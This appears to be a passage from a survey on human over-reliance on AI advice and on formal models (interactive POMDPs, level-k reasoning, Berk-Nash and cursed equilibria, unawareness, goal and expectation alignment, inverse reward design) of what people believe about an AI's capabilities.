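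Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were meant to establish the system's credibility, and they may have made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary practice.

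### An assistant that is always wrong

If over-reliance comes from a wrong belief, people should rely on an AI less once they have seen it fail. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with language models that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of the questions with the assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. It was right all four times for some participants and wrong all four times for others. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

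| Final question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Switched, assistant always right before | Switched, assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of | yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of | no | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure of, and had right | yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was sure of, and had right | no | 38% | 48% |

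The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, and the last two come from a third, which randomly assigned feedback among 420 participants. With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on reliance, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

The 61% may overstate the assistant's influence, because people who are unsure often change their minds anyway. The researchers estimate that people would switch by chance on about 40% of such questions, compared with 3% of questions they felt sure about. Still, being unsure is not a good reason to follow this assistant. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since people can choose the other answer.

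Participants without feedback could sometimes tell when the assistant was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right, and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting a false claim did not make people warier of the assistant later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to hold their position but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

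A fourth experiment, with feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had a track record, while human advisers won 50%. By the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to distinguish. People seem to begin with a high opinion of an AI and lower it when they learn of its mistakes.

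None of the experiments paid participants for right answers, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. People with money or health at stake might be more careful, though in daily life they seldom get such prompt and reliable feedback.

### Wrong belief or inattention

An observer who counts only accepted answers cannot tell Ana from Ben. The observer could distinguish them by asking each, before they choose, how often they think the AI is right, or by telling them how often it is actually right and seeing whether they act differently.

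The feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments works like that second test. It greatly reduced reliance on the bad assistant without making thinking easier or paying people to think more. Much of the over-reliance in that task was therefore probably a belief error.

Participants' ratings complicate this. Students who received feedback gave the always-wrong assistant an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although 61% had just followed its advice. Students without feedback in the second experiment noticed that the always-wrong assistant made more errors than the always-right one, but were equally likely to follow either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, similarly found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but accepted half of them. Participants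 seem to have known that the aid was fallible and used it anyway. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, however, students gave their ratings after the last conversation and its feedback, so a student may have trusted the assistant, learned that it had misled her again, and only then given it a low rating.

Holstein and colleagues varied participants' incentives without changing the information they had about the AI. The 180 online participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestion and its confidence on the screen. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they chose to classify the image themselves and got it right. The bonus group accepted the AI's suggestion on 13% of images, compared with 51% in the first group.

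So belief alone does not determine reliance, although this does not show that anyone's belief was correct. A bonus for independent work could make both Ana and Ben stop accepting every answer. Reliance also fell by less than it seems, because people with the bonus chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer in 45% of cases, compared with 17% in the first group. Some honestly agreed with the AI, but others admitted they were collecting the bonus. The bonus group's overall accuracy was slightly lower than the first group's.

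Ben decides not to check, whereas an overloaded operator may intend to check and fail to notice the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on competing tasks fits the operator better. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn against assuming such lapses too readily, because what looks like complacency often results from complicated decisions under uncertainty. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure left the frequency of automation bias at about 7%, though the resulting errors were larger. If people followed bad advice mainly for lack of time, hurrying them should have made automation bias more common. This evidence is weak, however, because the study had only 38 instances in total and could easily have missed a change.

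Correcting Ana's beliefs will help her. Ben needs easier checks or a better reason to do them, and the overloaded operator needs fewer things to watch.

### What changes reliance

An intervention can reduce over-reliance by making people accept less AI advice overall, both good and bad. This is an improvement only if the advice they stop accepting is more often bad than good, which is not the case for several popular interventions.

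*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a randomized experiment in which 400 people had an AI's help to solve logic problems and estimate quantities from images. Some saw a permanent warning not to rely on the AI, others saw its uncertain words highlighted, and others saw answers that were implied but not stated, so they had to draw the conclusion themselves. Each approach reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but the approaches generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on it badly.

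Explanations have also performed poorly. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Similarly, the citations in Chanda and colleagues' study persuaded doctors of wrong answers as well as right ones.

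Showing people the AI's confidence looks more promising, as Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with stated certainty suggested. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, the group without a bonus accepted the AI's suggestion on 73% of the images that suited the AI better and 22% of those that suited people better. Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so some of this difference may have come from participants looking at the images rather than from the display.

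A third group in that experiment could earn a 6 pence bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low. Their accuracy on images where people were the better judges was 57%, compared with 50% for the group without a bonus. They also accepted fewer suggestions where the AI was the better judge, 52% instead of 73%, though their accuracy on those images did not fall. Overall, the targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, and people finished fewer images.

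Of these interventions, quick feedback on whether the AI was right most clearly helps people tell a good assistant from a bad one. It is also the hardest to provide, because people usually ask an AI about things they do not know, and they may learn the outcome months later or never.

### What a formal model needs

Some models of people working with machines represent each person's trust as a single number. If that number is fixed, it cannot explain why people accepted an AI's suggestions at different rates when Holstein and colleagues changed the pay. Nor can it explain why Chanda and colleagues' doctors resisted nearly all wrong answers when the citations looked weak but gave in to most of them when the citations looked strong.

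Recent experience also matters, and bad outcomes can affect people more than good ones. In the naval game studied by Parakh and Feigh, players became more cautious after heavy losses, while large wins changed their strategies much less. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range. Someone who reacts this way can go from relying on an AI too much to relying on it too little, even though the AI hasn't changed.

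A usable model must therefore include the cost of checking, the stakes, some chance that the person misses an error she meant to look for, and a belief *q* that varies by type of task and changes with feedback. Even then, an AI may be unable to infer that belief from the person's choices. Ana thinks errors are half as common as Ben does, and checking costs her half as much. These differences cancel in the inequality for checking, so both check only when *G* + *L* exceeds 37.5. An AI that saw only their choices could never learn that one of them had misjudged it.

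## How an AI can represent a person's beliefs about it

An AI can allow for Ana's mistake only if it keeps some record of what she might believe. That record is a *second-order belief*, a belief about someone else's belief. In this case, it is the AI's belief about a person's capability belief. The record can be as small as one probability or as large as a full model of the person, including her own model of the AI. A larger record can represent more kinds of error, but it soon requires too much computation.

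### A terse instruction

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to book a meeting for Thursday afternoon. The assistant cannot see her calendar, but she may think it can. If she thinks so, she expects it to find a free slot, so it should ask her when she is free. If she knows it can't, she has probably checked that the afternoon is free, so it should pick a time.

The assistant starts with even odds between the two. It also has an estimate of how people write. Users who think it can see the calendar give an instruction this terse with probability 0.8. Users who know it can't usually add some detail, and are this terse with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user thinks it can see her calendar is now

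0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Suppose answering a question takes her three minutes. If she was relying on the assistant to avoid clashes, she loses five minutes on average when it books without asking. If she had already checked, she loses none. When the two cases are equally likely, booking without asking loses her 2.5 minutes on average, so it is better than asking. When the probability that she was relying on the assistant is 0.8, the average loss is 4 minutes, so the assistant should ask.

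The result depends heavily on the estimate of how people write. If the two probabilities were really 0.6 and 0.5, the terse instruction would be weak evidence, the posterior would be about 0.55, and the assistant should book.

### Putting the person inside the state

That assistant needed only a single number for one belief at one time, but a general method has to represent beliefs about many things and how they change as the person sees more. The most complete method is the *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*.

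A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state. It receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In an interactive POMDP, each *interactive state* is a pair (*s*, *m*), where *s* describes the physical world and *m* is a model of another agent.

An AI's model of a rational person contains her rewards, her available actions, what she can observe, how actions change the world, and her current belief. That belief covers both the physical world and possible models of the AI, and the probabilities she gives those models represent her view of the AI's capabilities. For example, a user who thinks the AI can see her calendar gives high probability to models in which the AI's observations include the calendar.

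After the AI takes action *a* and observes *o*, it updates its belief *b* to

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) × P(*h* | *m*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *h*) × *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*, *h*) × P(*m*′ | *m*, *s*′, *a*, *h*),

where the sum runs over the old states *s*, the old models *m* and the person's possible actions *h*. The term P(*h* | *m*) is the chance that a person with model *m* would do *h*. In the calendar example, this term supplied the 0.8 and the 0.2. *T* and *O* do the same work as in an ordinary POMDP. The last term is the chance that the person's beliefs change from *m* to *m*′, given what she would have seen. To compute it, the AI has to simulate her learning, and part of what she is learning about is the AI.

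Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that the AI can neither read nor directly alter the other agent's model. It can change that agent's beliefs only by doing something the agent can observe.

### Where to stop

The AI has a belief about the user's belief about the AI's belief, and so on. If the nesting is unlimited, an algorithm can approach the exact belief update but never finish computing it, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite number of levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. An AI needs at least level 2 to represent what a user thinks the AI knows.

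Even a finite hierarchy takes a lot of computation. If the AI considers *M* models at each level, solving a level-*l* problem means solving on the order of *M*^*l* POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. No general algorithm can solve every POMDP that runs forever, and large POMDPs usually can't be solved exactly even over a fixed number of steps.

The cut-off also means the AI may mispredict a person who reasons further than the deepest model it holds. Adding levels never removes this problem completely, because a perfect AI would have to model a person who was modeling that same AI in full. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this self-reference to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

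In practice, a few levels of nested beliefs may be enough to model people. According to *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), psychologists find that people get worse at questions about beliefs as the nesting gets deeper. But nesting depth is a poor measure of difficulty, since some deeply nested questions have shortcuts. A language model may answer a question about what Ana thinks Ben thinks the model knows without tracking each of those beliefs.

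### Cheaper records

Several methods still store a belief but need less computation. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) replace the full nested belief with a set of samples, which reduces the computation needed to track beliefs but not to compare plans. The method in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) chooses each action as if all uncertainty would disappear afterwards, so it can solve ordinary MDPs instead of POMDPs. An AI that plans this way places no value on asking a question just to find out what a user believes, because it expects to know soon anyway.

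*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses an interactive POMDP only to track beliefs and never solves it for the best plan. In its task, a person teaches an AI a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in one and blue cards in the other. The AI keeps several models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly two biases affect her. One bias leads her to keep showing typical examples when she should be ruling out alternatives, and the other leads her to expect the AI's remarks to be about the rule she has in mind. When the AI's belief differs enough from what the teacher seems to think it believes, the AI tells her which rule it thinks she is trying to teach and which alternative is still possible.

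Thirty people each taught this learner and two simpler ones that could also make two statements at a time. People chose more informative cards after feedback from the learner that tracked their beliefs, and they rated its feedback as more useful. Other gains were small or absent. Sessions took about as long with every learner, people were no more confident in the one that tracked their beliefs, and many said they could not tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the task was too simple to show much more.

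A simpler method is to count the successes and failures the person has seen. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) keeps these two counts for each robot action and takes the share of successes as the person's estimate of the robot's chance of succeeding. If both counts start at one, she thinks the robot will succeed half the time. After she sees three successes, the counts are four and one, and her estimate is 0.8. The person in this model follows a fixed policy and does not reason about the robot's reasoning, so there is no hierarchy of mutual reasoning to cut off.

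Lee and colleagues tested this with 28 people, who each worked with a real robot to fill shopping lists. Neither partner could pick up every item. Over the last three of five rounds, pairs scored higher when the robot used this model than when it used a standard planner. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from storing the person's belief, because the robot also learned what the person could pick up and received an extra reward for making that belief more accurate.

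In a model based on simple counts, a failure also has the same weight as a success, and seeing the AI fail with a cup doesn't change how well the person expects it to handle a bottle. Vafa and colleagues' survey suggests that people do not learn this way.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses an even simpler representation, a single number for the person's trust in the whole system. This number is easy to track, but it cannot represent someone who is right to trust a robot with plastic bottles but wrong to trust it with wine glasses.

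### Reasoning one step ahead of the other player

Another way to limit the hierarchy is to fix a starting point and let each player reason one step beyond the other. Economists call this *level-k reasoning*. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use it to make assistance games easier to solve, with four levels:

- H0 is a human who acts as if she were working alone.
- R1 is a robot that assumes it is watching H0, and infers her goal from what she does.
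- H2 is a human who expects to face R1 and chooses actions that will teach it.
- R3 is a robot that assumes it is watching H2, and interprets her actions as teaching.

In one example, a human and then a robot each place one of the last two blocks in a building task. Each block can go at the side or on top. There are two possible goals. Under the first, both blocks belong at the side. Under the second, one belongs at the side and one on top, in either order. A correctly placed block earns 1 point and a misplaced one loses 1.

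Suppose the human wants both at the side, and R1 gives that goal a prior probability *b*. She puts her block at the side. H0 would always do that under the first goal, but only half the time under the second, where either block can go first. R1's posterior for the true goal is therefore

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*).

The posterior is below one half whenever *b* is below 1/3. If *b* is 0.2, the posterior is 1/3, so R1 puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. No single move of hers can correct R1, since putting her own block on top instead would be a mistake under her goal and would convince R1 that she had the other goal.

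H2 avoids this by thinking about how R1 will respond. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that she expects R1 to respond with some randomness but to favor the better move. With *b* at 0.2 and a moderate amount of randomness, R1 follows a side block with another side block about 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block about 12% of the time. Under the first goal, starting with a side block is then worth about 0.68 to her and starting with a top block about −0.24. Under the second goal, a side block is worth about 1.32 and a top block about 1.76. A fully rational H2 therefore starts with a side block for the first goal and a top block for the second. R3 knows this, so when it sees a side block it becomes certain that she has the first goal, whatever its prior was.

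The randomness is essential because if H2 expected R1 to pick the better move every time, then with *b* at 0.2 both of her moves would be worth the same under each goal, and R1 couldn't learn the goal from her choice. As R1 becomes more reliable, the difference in value between her moves shrinks exponentially, and she has to be more exact to act on it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 play optimally whenever each goal has its own signal and the human can send it without giving anything up. Checking a game for this property takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. That is far less computation than an interactive POMDP requires, but many tasks lack the property because teaching often takes effort or interferes with the task.

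Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a pair of strategies in which the human teaches the robot she actually faces and the robot correctly interprets her teaching, rather than stopping at a fixed level of reasoning. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, human and robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the robot assumed the human was not teaching. When the simulated human's choices were much noisier, the figures fell to 29% and 24%.

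There can be several such pairs. For example, a blue button can mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red object", as long as the human and the robot agree on which. As in the original assistance game, the human must also track what the robot believes.

### When the person predicts the robot wrongly

H2's signals work because she knows how R1 infers goals and how it responds. Suppose instead that she thinks the robot ignores her actions. If she wants one block in each position, she no longer has a reason to start with the top one, so she starts at the side half the time. When she does, R3 treats the side block as proof of the other goal and builds the wrong shape.

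She may behave the same way if she overestimates the robot. If she thinks it already knows her goal, she expects it to complete the shape whichever block she places first, so she again chooses at random. R3 could not tell from her move which mistake she was making, or even that she was making one.

Suppose the robot's prior is accurate, so 20% of people want both blocks at the side, and the robot always makes the move that looks best to it. The highest possible reward is 2.

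| What the person does | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, as H2 does | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Chooses at random when either order would do | 1.6 | 1.2 |

R3 does better only if more than half of people teach it. Milli and Dragan found the same problem with robots that assume they have a teacher. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot like R3 gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. They are partly right, because a person who learns R3's convention can get either shape, while someone who wants both blocks at the side has no way to get R1 to put them there. But people have to learn R3's convention first, and the first few shapes may be wrong.

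### Beliefs that experience does not correct

In an interactive POMDP, the person can start with false beliefs and still learn from what she sees. But some people never learn the truth because it is not among the possibilities they consider. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes what such people end up believing. It separates the *objective game*, which is how the world works, from each player's *subjective model*, which is the set of possibilities she considers. Her model is misspecified if that set does not include the truth.

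A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each player's strategy is the best one given her belief, and her belief is the closest fit to the evidence among the possibilities she considers. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(*Q*/*Q*θ), where *Q* is the true probability of what she sees and *Q*θ is its probability under possibility θ. The average weights each action by how often she takes it, so actions she never takes don't constrain her belief.

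Suppose a user assumes that an AI is equally accurate on every task, when it is actually right on 95% of routine tasks and 45% of unusual ones. She has equal numbers of each. With the earlier supervisor's stakes, a gain of 10 for a correct result and a loss of 20 for an error, she should delegate a task only if the AI has at least a 2/3 chance of getting it right. If she delegates everything, the single accuracy that best fits what she sees is 70%, which is above 2/3, so she continues to delegate everything. She gains 1 per task on average, but would have gained 4.25 by delegating only the routine tasks. More experience does not help, because she keeps estimating one accuracy for both kinds of task.

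In a second equilibrium, she begins by thinking that the AI is right half the time, so she never delegates. Like the underestimates described earlier, this belief lasts only because she gathers no evidence, and a few trials could change it. Her over-reliance in the first equilibrium would persist through any number of trials unless she began to record the two kinds of task separately.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. Neither has any effect, but performance tends to improve after an unusually bad attempt and worsen after an unusually good one. The instructor doesn't allow for this, and concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. Similarly, someone who rewords her prompt after each bad answer could become convinced that her rewording helps.

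Berk-Nash equilibrium suits lasting errors about what an AI can do, especially when a person's categories are too coarse. The designer must specify which possibilities the person considers, and that is hard to know. The theory describes where behavior settles, if it does, and assumes that players believe their environment is stable. The behavior of a user whose assistant changes every few months may never settle.

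### Ignoring what an action reveals

People can also know how often an AI takes an action without considering why it did so this time. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models this mistake. A *cursed* player correctly predicts how often others take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on private information. She puts weight χ on the belief that others' actions are unrelated to what they know, and weight 1 − χ on the correct belief, so a larger χ means a larger error.

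In their example, a used car costs $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which it is, so the seller will agree to the sale only if the car is a lemon. A rational buyer works this out and refuses. A cursed buyer thinks a car on offer has a χ/2 chance of being good, so she values it at $1,500χ and buys the lemon if χ is above 2/3.

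An AI's hesitation can be informative in the same way. Suppose 20% of code changes contain a serious fault, and an assistant asks for confirmation exactly when it has found one. A rational user who sees the question knows that there is a fault. A cursed user gives it a probability of (1 − χ) + 0.2χ, which is 0.6 if χ is 0.5. If χ is 1, her estimate stays at 0.2, because she assumes the assistant is equally likely to ask whether or not there is a fault.

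This is a specific kind of error about what the AI knows. The user may know that the assistant has inspected the code, whereas the user in the calendar example is wrong about what the assistant can see.

Eyster and Rabin found that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fit the experiments they analyzed better than full rationality did, except in one condition of one experiment. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, object that people who have played long enough to know how often others take each action should also have noticed that they keep losing money. Cohen and Li therefore keep the reasoning error but drop the equilibrium requirement that players know these frequencies.

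They also show how this error differs from level-k reasoning. In one of their games, a first player sees whether conditions are good, which has probability 3/4, and joins only if they are. A second player then decides whether to enter without seeing the conditions. Her payoff from entering is 1 if the first player has joined. If not, it is −1 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones. Since the first player stays away only in bad conditions, the expected payoff from entering is 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2. A cursed player expects to be alone a quarter of the time but thinks her average payoff when alone is −2, so she values entry at 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4 and enters. A level-k player might enter at level 1, but never at level 2. The cursed player enters however many steps she reasons through, because she makes the same mistake at each one.

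Telling people the facts may not correct this error. Cohen and Li cite an experiment by Nagel and colleagues (2025) in which people bid against computers that copied their own past bids. The results are evidence against the idea that cursed players simply hold false beliefs about how others behave. Seeing the action may help more. In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), players learn from actions they have observed and neglect only what hypothetical actions would reveal. On that theory, the user would learn from the assistant's question when it appeared, but she could still err earlier by turning off such questions because most changes are fine.

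### Actions the person has never thought of

All of these models assume that the person assigns some probability, however low, to each thing the AI might do. But a user may never have considered that her assistant could run the code it writes, so she has no belief about how likely that is. Game theorists call this *unawareness*. Bayes' rule cannot correct it, because the rule only revises probabilities she already has.

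In an example from *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007), player A can end the game at once, which pays each player 1, or pass the turn to player B. One of B's two moves would make passing worthwhile for A, and the other leaves A with 0. If A knows about both moves, there is an equilibrium in which A passes and B makes the move that helps A. If A has never thought of that move, A ends the game. Ordinary equilibrium analysis misses this because it treats the available moves as common knowledge.

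Halpern and Rêgo replace the single game with a set of games, one for the modeler and one for each version that a player might believe is real. Each player has a strategy for each version she might believe in. She can become aware of more during play, for instance by seeing someone make a move that is new to her. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) similarly uses a "forest" of game trees, one for each level of awareness, in which players can reason only about others who are aware of no more than they are. If an AI has ten features that a user might or might not have thought of, the model could need as many as 1,024 trees.

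Unawareness is a good way to represent the most basic errors about what an AI can do, in which a person has never considered a capability at all. A user who has never thought of her assistant running code will not ask it to test a program, which wastes a useful capability. She also will not forbid it to run a program on her company's live database, which could be dangerous.

People sometimes know that they may have missed something. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual" move, which stands for anything the other player might do that a player cannot name. The player guesses its value. A manager who cannot list everything an AI agent might do with her password may still refuse to hand it over because she thinks some of the possibilities would be bad. If she guesses that they are harmless, the virtual move does not protect her.

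## Goals and rewards written for a misunderstood AI

People write instructions for the AI they imagine, so they may not forbid things they don't know it can do. In *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) criticized most alignment research for sidelining people or making unrealistic assumptions about how they interact with AI. Sarath Sreedharan and Malek Mechergui have since built formal models of the problem, first for goals and then for rewards.

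### A goal with parts left out

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. She wants it made with good leaves but doesn't say so in her request. The leaves closest to the robot are poor, so its shortest plan uses those. She has also told the robot that she expects it to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

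The model describes the world as a set of facts that are each true or false. An action has some facts that must hold before the AI can take it, some that it makes true and some that it makes false. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. The problem has these parts:

- the AI's model, which consists of its real actions and the real starting state;
- the human's model, which consists of the actions and starting state she believes the AI has;
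- the stated goal *G*ᴴ;
- the true goal *G*\*, which contains *G*ᴴ and possibly more;
- the plan πᴴ that she believes the AI could follow.

A stated goal is *misaligned* if the AI has some sequence of actions that achieves *G*ᴴ but not all of *G*\*. A request for tea is misaligned in this sense if the robot can make the tea from poor leaves. The definition does not depend on the human's model of the robot, since a user who understood the robot perfectly could still forget to ask for good leaves. But a user's model helps explain what she leaves out. If she can't imagine tea made without water, she would never specify that it should contain water. For the same reason, asking her whether tea is all she needs would not help, but she can say whether she would mind tea made without water.

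The robot can't carry out her plan, but it can simulate the plan in the human's model to find the final state she expects. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that this state contains everything in *G*\*. If the robot can reproduce the whole state another way, it can satisfy her without asking her anything. Here it can't, because the state includes the fact that the robot has used the ladder, so it has to find out which facts she cares about.

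The AI gives each fact *f* a probability of being in the goal, proportional to exp(−β|*C*(πᴴ) − *C*(*f*)|). *C*(πᴴ) is the number of actions in the human's plan, *C*(*f*) is the number in the shortest plan in her model that achieves the stated goal plus *f*, and β sets how closely people are assumed to stick to efficient plans. Suppose she could make tea with poor leaves in three actions, but her plan takes six, the fewest needed for tea with good leaves. With β at 1, the good leaves get a weight of 1, because wanting them fully explains the length of her plan. A fact she could have achieved in three actions gets a weight of about 0.05.

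The AI decides which questions to ask first using these probabilities and an estimate of how much each answer would help determine whether it can satisfy her. It stops when she confirms something it can't achieve, or when it finds a plan that achieves everything she has confirmed and everything it has not yet asked about. In the tea example, it asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight.

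Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists, given a limit on the number of questions, is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. The proof takes any ordinary planning problem and adds a person who believes the AI has a single action that achieves the goal. Her plan is that one imaginary action, so the AI still has to solve the original problem. The difficulty in this proof comes from planning, and the AI would face it even if her beliefs were correct.

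The tests used 25 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries. The researchers removed one fact from each goal and created the simulated person's model by deleting some of the restrictions on actions and some of the facts that actions make false. The person therefore tended to overestimate the AI. In 13 problems, the AI asked no questions because it could achieve everything the person expected. In the other 12, it still had to ask some. It asked 5.9 out of a possible 7 questions in one block-stacking problem, and 29.3 out of 55 in a problem about planetary rovers, which is more than most users would put up with.

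### Expectations about behavior

Goals of this kind require actions whose outcomes are certain. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to Markov decision processes, where outcomes can be random and the person writes a reward function. The human's model and the AI's model can have different actions, transition probabilities and discount factors. Both models have the same states and starting state, so the framework covers mistaken beliefs about what an AI can do, but not about what it has seen.

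The person begins with expectations about the AI's behavior. The framework defines these using *occupancy frequency*, roughly the share of its time that the AI spends in a state, with later steps counting for less. Each expectation in the *expectation set* has the form ⟨*S*ₑ, *O*, *k*⟩, where *S*ₑ is a set of states, *O* is a comparison such as "=" or ">", and *k* is a number between 0 and 1. For example, ⟨{server room}, =, 0⟩ means that a delivery robot must never enter the server room, and ⟨{desk}, >, 0⟩ means that it must have some chance of reaching the desk. People don't think in these terms, but the notation can express most expectations about which states an AI should visit and how often.

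The human then looks for a reward that would produce the behavior she expects. She predicts the AI's behavior with the *planning function* 𝒫ᴴ, which takes a task and a reward and returns the set of policies she thinks the AI might choose. A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy in that set meets all her expectations in her model. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the AI's model fails an expectation in that model. The AI should look for an *expectation-aligned* policy, which meets all her expectations in the AI's model, or recognize that none exists.

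Giving the AI the expectation set itself may be harder for the human than writing a reward function, because the set may be very long while a reward function can be a few lines of code. She would also leave out anything she thought impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

### Two reversed switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some tasks no reward is both acceptable to the supervisor and effective in reality. Their example has a starting state and two end states, one safe and one unsafe. The AI can press switch A or switch B, after which it can take no further action. In reality, A leads to the safe state and B to the unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the opposite. She expects the AI to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one.

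In this framework, rewards attach to actions taken in states. Since the AI cannot act in the end states, a reward function here consists of just two numbers, *r*_A for pressing A and *r*_B for pressing B. The proof has three steps:

1. In the human's model only B leads to the safe state, so she accepts a reward only if she expects the AI to press B.
2. She expects the AI to choose an optimal policy, so B must be optimal, which means that *r*_B ≥ *r*_A.
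3. The same two numbers determine what is optimal in reality, so B is optimal there too. It leads to the unsafe state, and the reward is misspecified.

A reward that reliably worked would need *r*_A > *r*_B, but she would reject it because she would expect it to send the AI to the unsafe state.

This example depends on what the reward can refer to. If she could attach rewards to the end states, she could give 1 for the safe state and −1 for the unsafe one. The AI would then press B in her model but A in reality, and the outcome would be fine for her.

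But changing where rewards attach does not always help. Suppose a robot must visit both the kitchen and the garage, and it earns a room's reward for every minute it spends there. It can stay in each room as long as it likes. The supervisor thinks the robot will enter the kitchen first and can then go through a one-way door to the garage. In reality, it enters the garage first, and the one-way door leads to the kitchen. In the supervisor's model, the robot moves on only if the garage's reward is at least as high as the kitchen's. In reality, it is certain to move on only if the kitchen's reward is higher, so no pair of rewards satisfies both conditions.

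A reward for having visited both rooms would work if the state recorded where the robot had been. The person's expectations are the same in both models, but a reward of the form she is using may not be able to express them in both. So the theorem does not prove that she lacks a consistent objective.

### The search for a true reward

The theorem matters most for methods that treat a written reward as evidence about a hidden true reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot without considering that it might encounter lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it follows her reward and drives in. The paper proposes that the robot should instead treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wanted, taking into account the environment she had in mind.

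The main assumption is that the more a designer would truly value the behavior a reward produces in the *training environment*, the environment she designed the reward for, the more likely she is to write that reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Alice's training environment had no lava, so a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior there. The robot cannot tell whether she minds lava, so it plans cautiously and avoids it.

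This method corrects for situations the designer didn't consider, but it relies on knowing how the AI behaves in the situations she did consider. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes as given the reward she wrote, the rewards she could have written, and the behavior each one produces. In the switch example, the supervisor writes a reward for pressing B, and B actually leads to the unsafe state. An AI that used its own model as the training environment would take her reward as evidence that she wanted the unsafe state.

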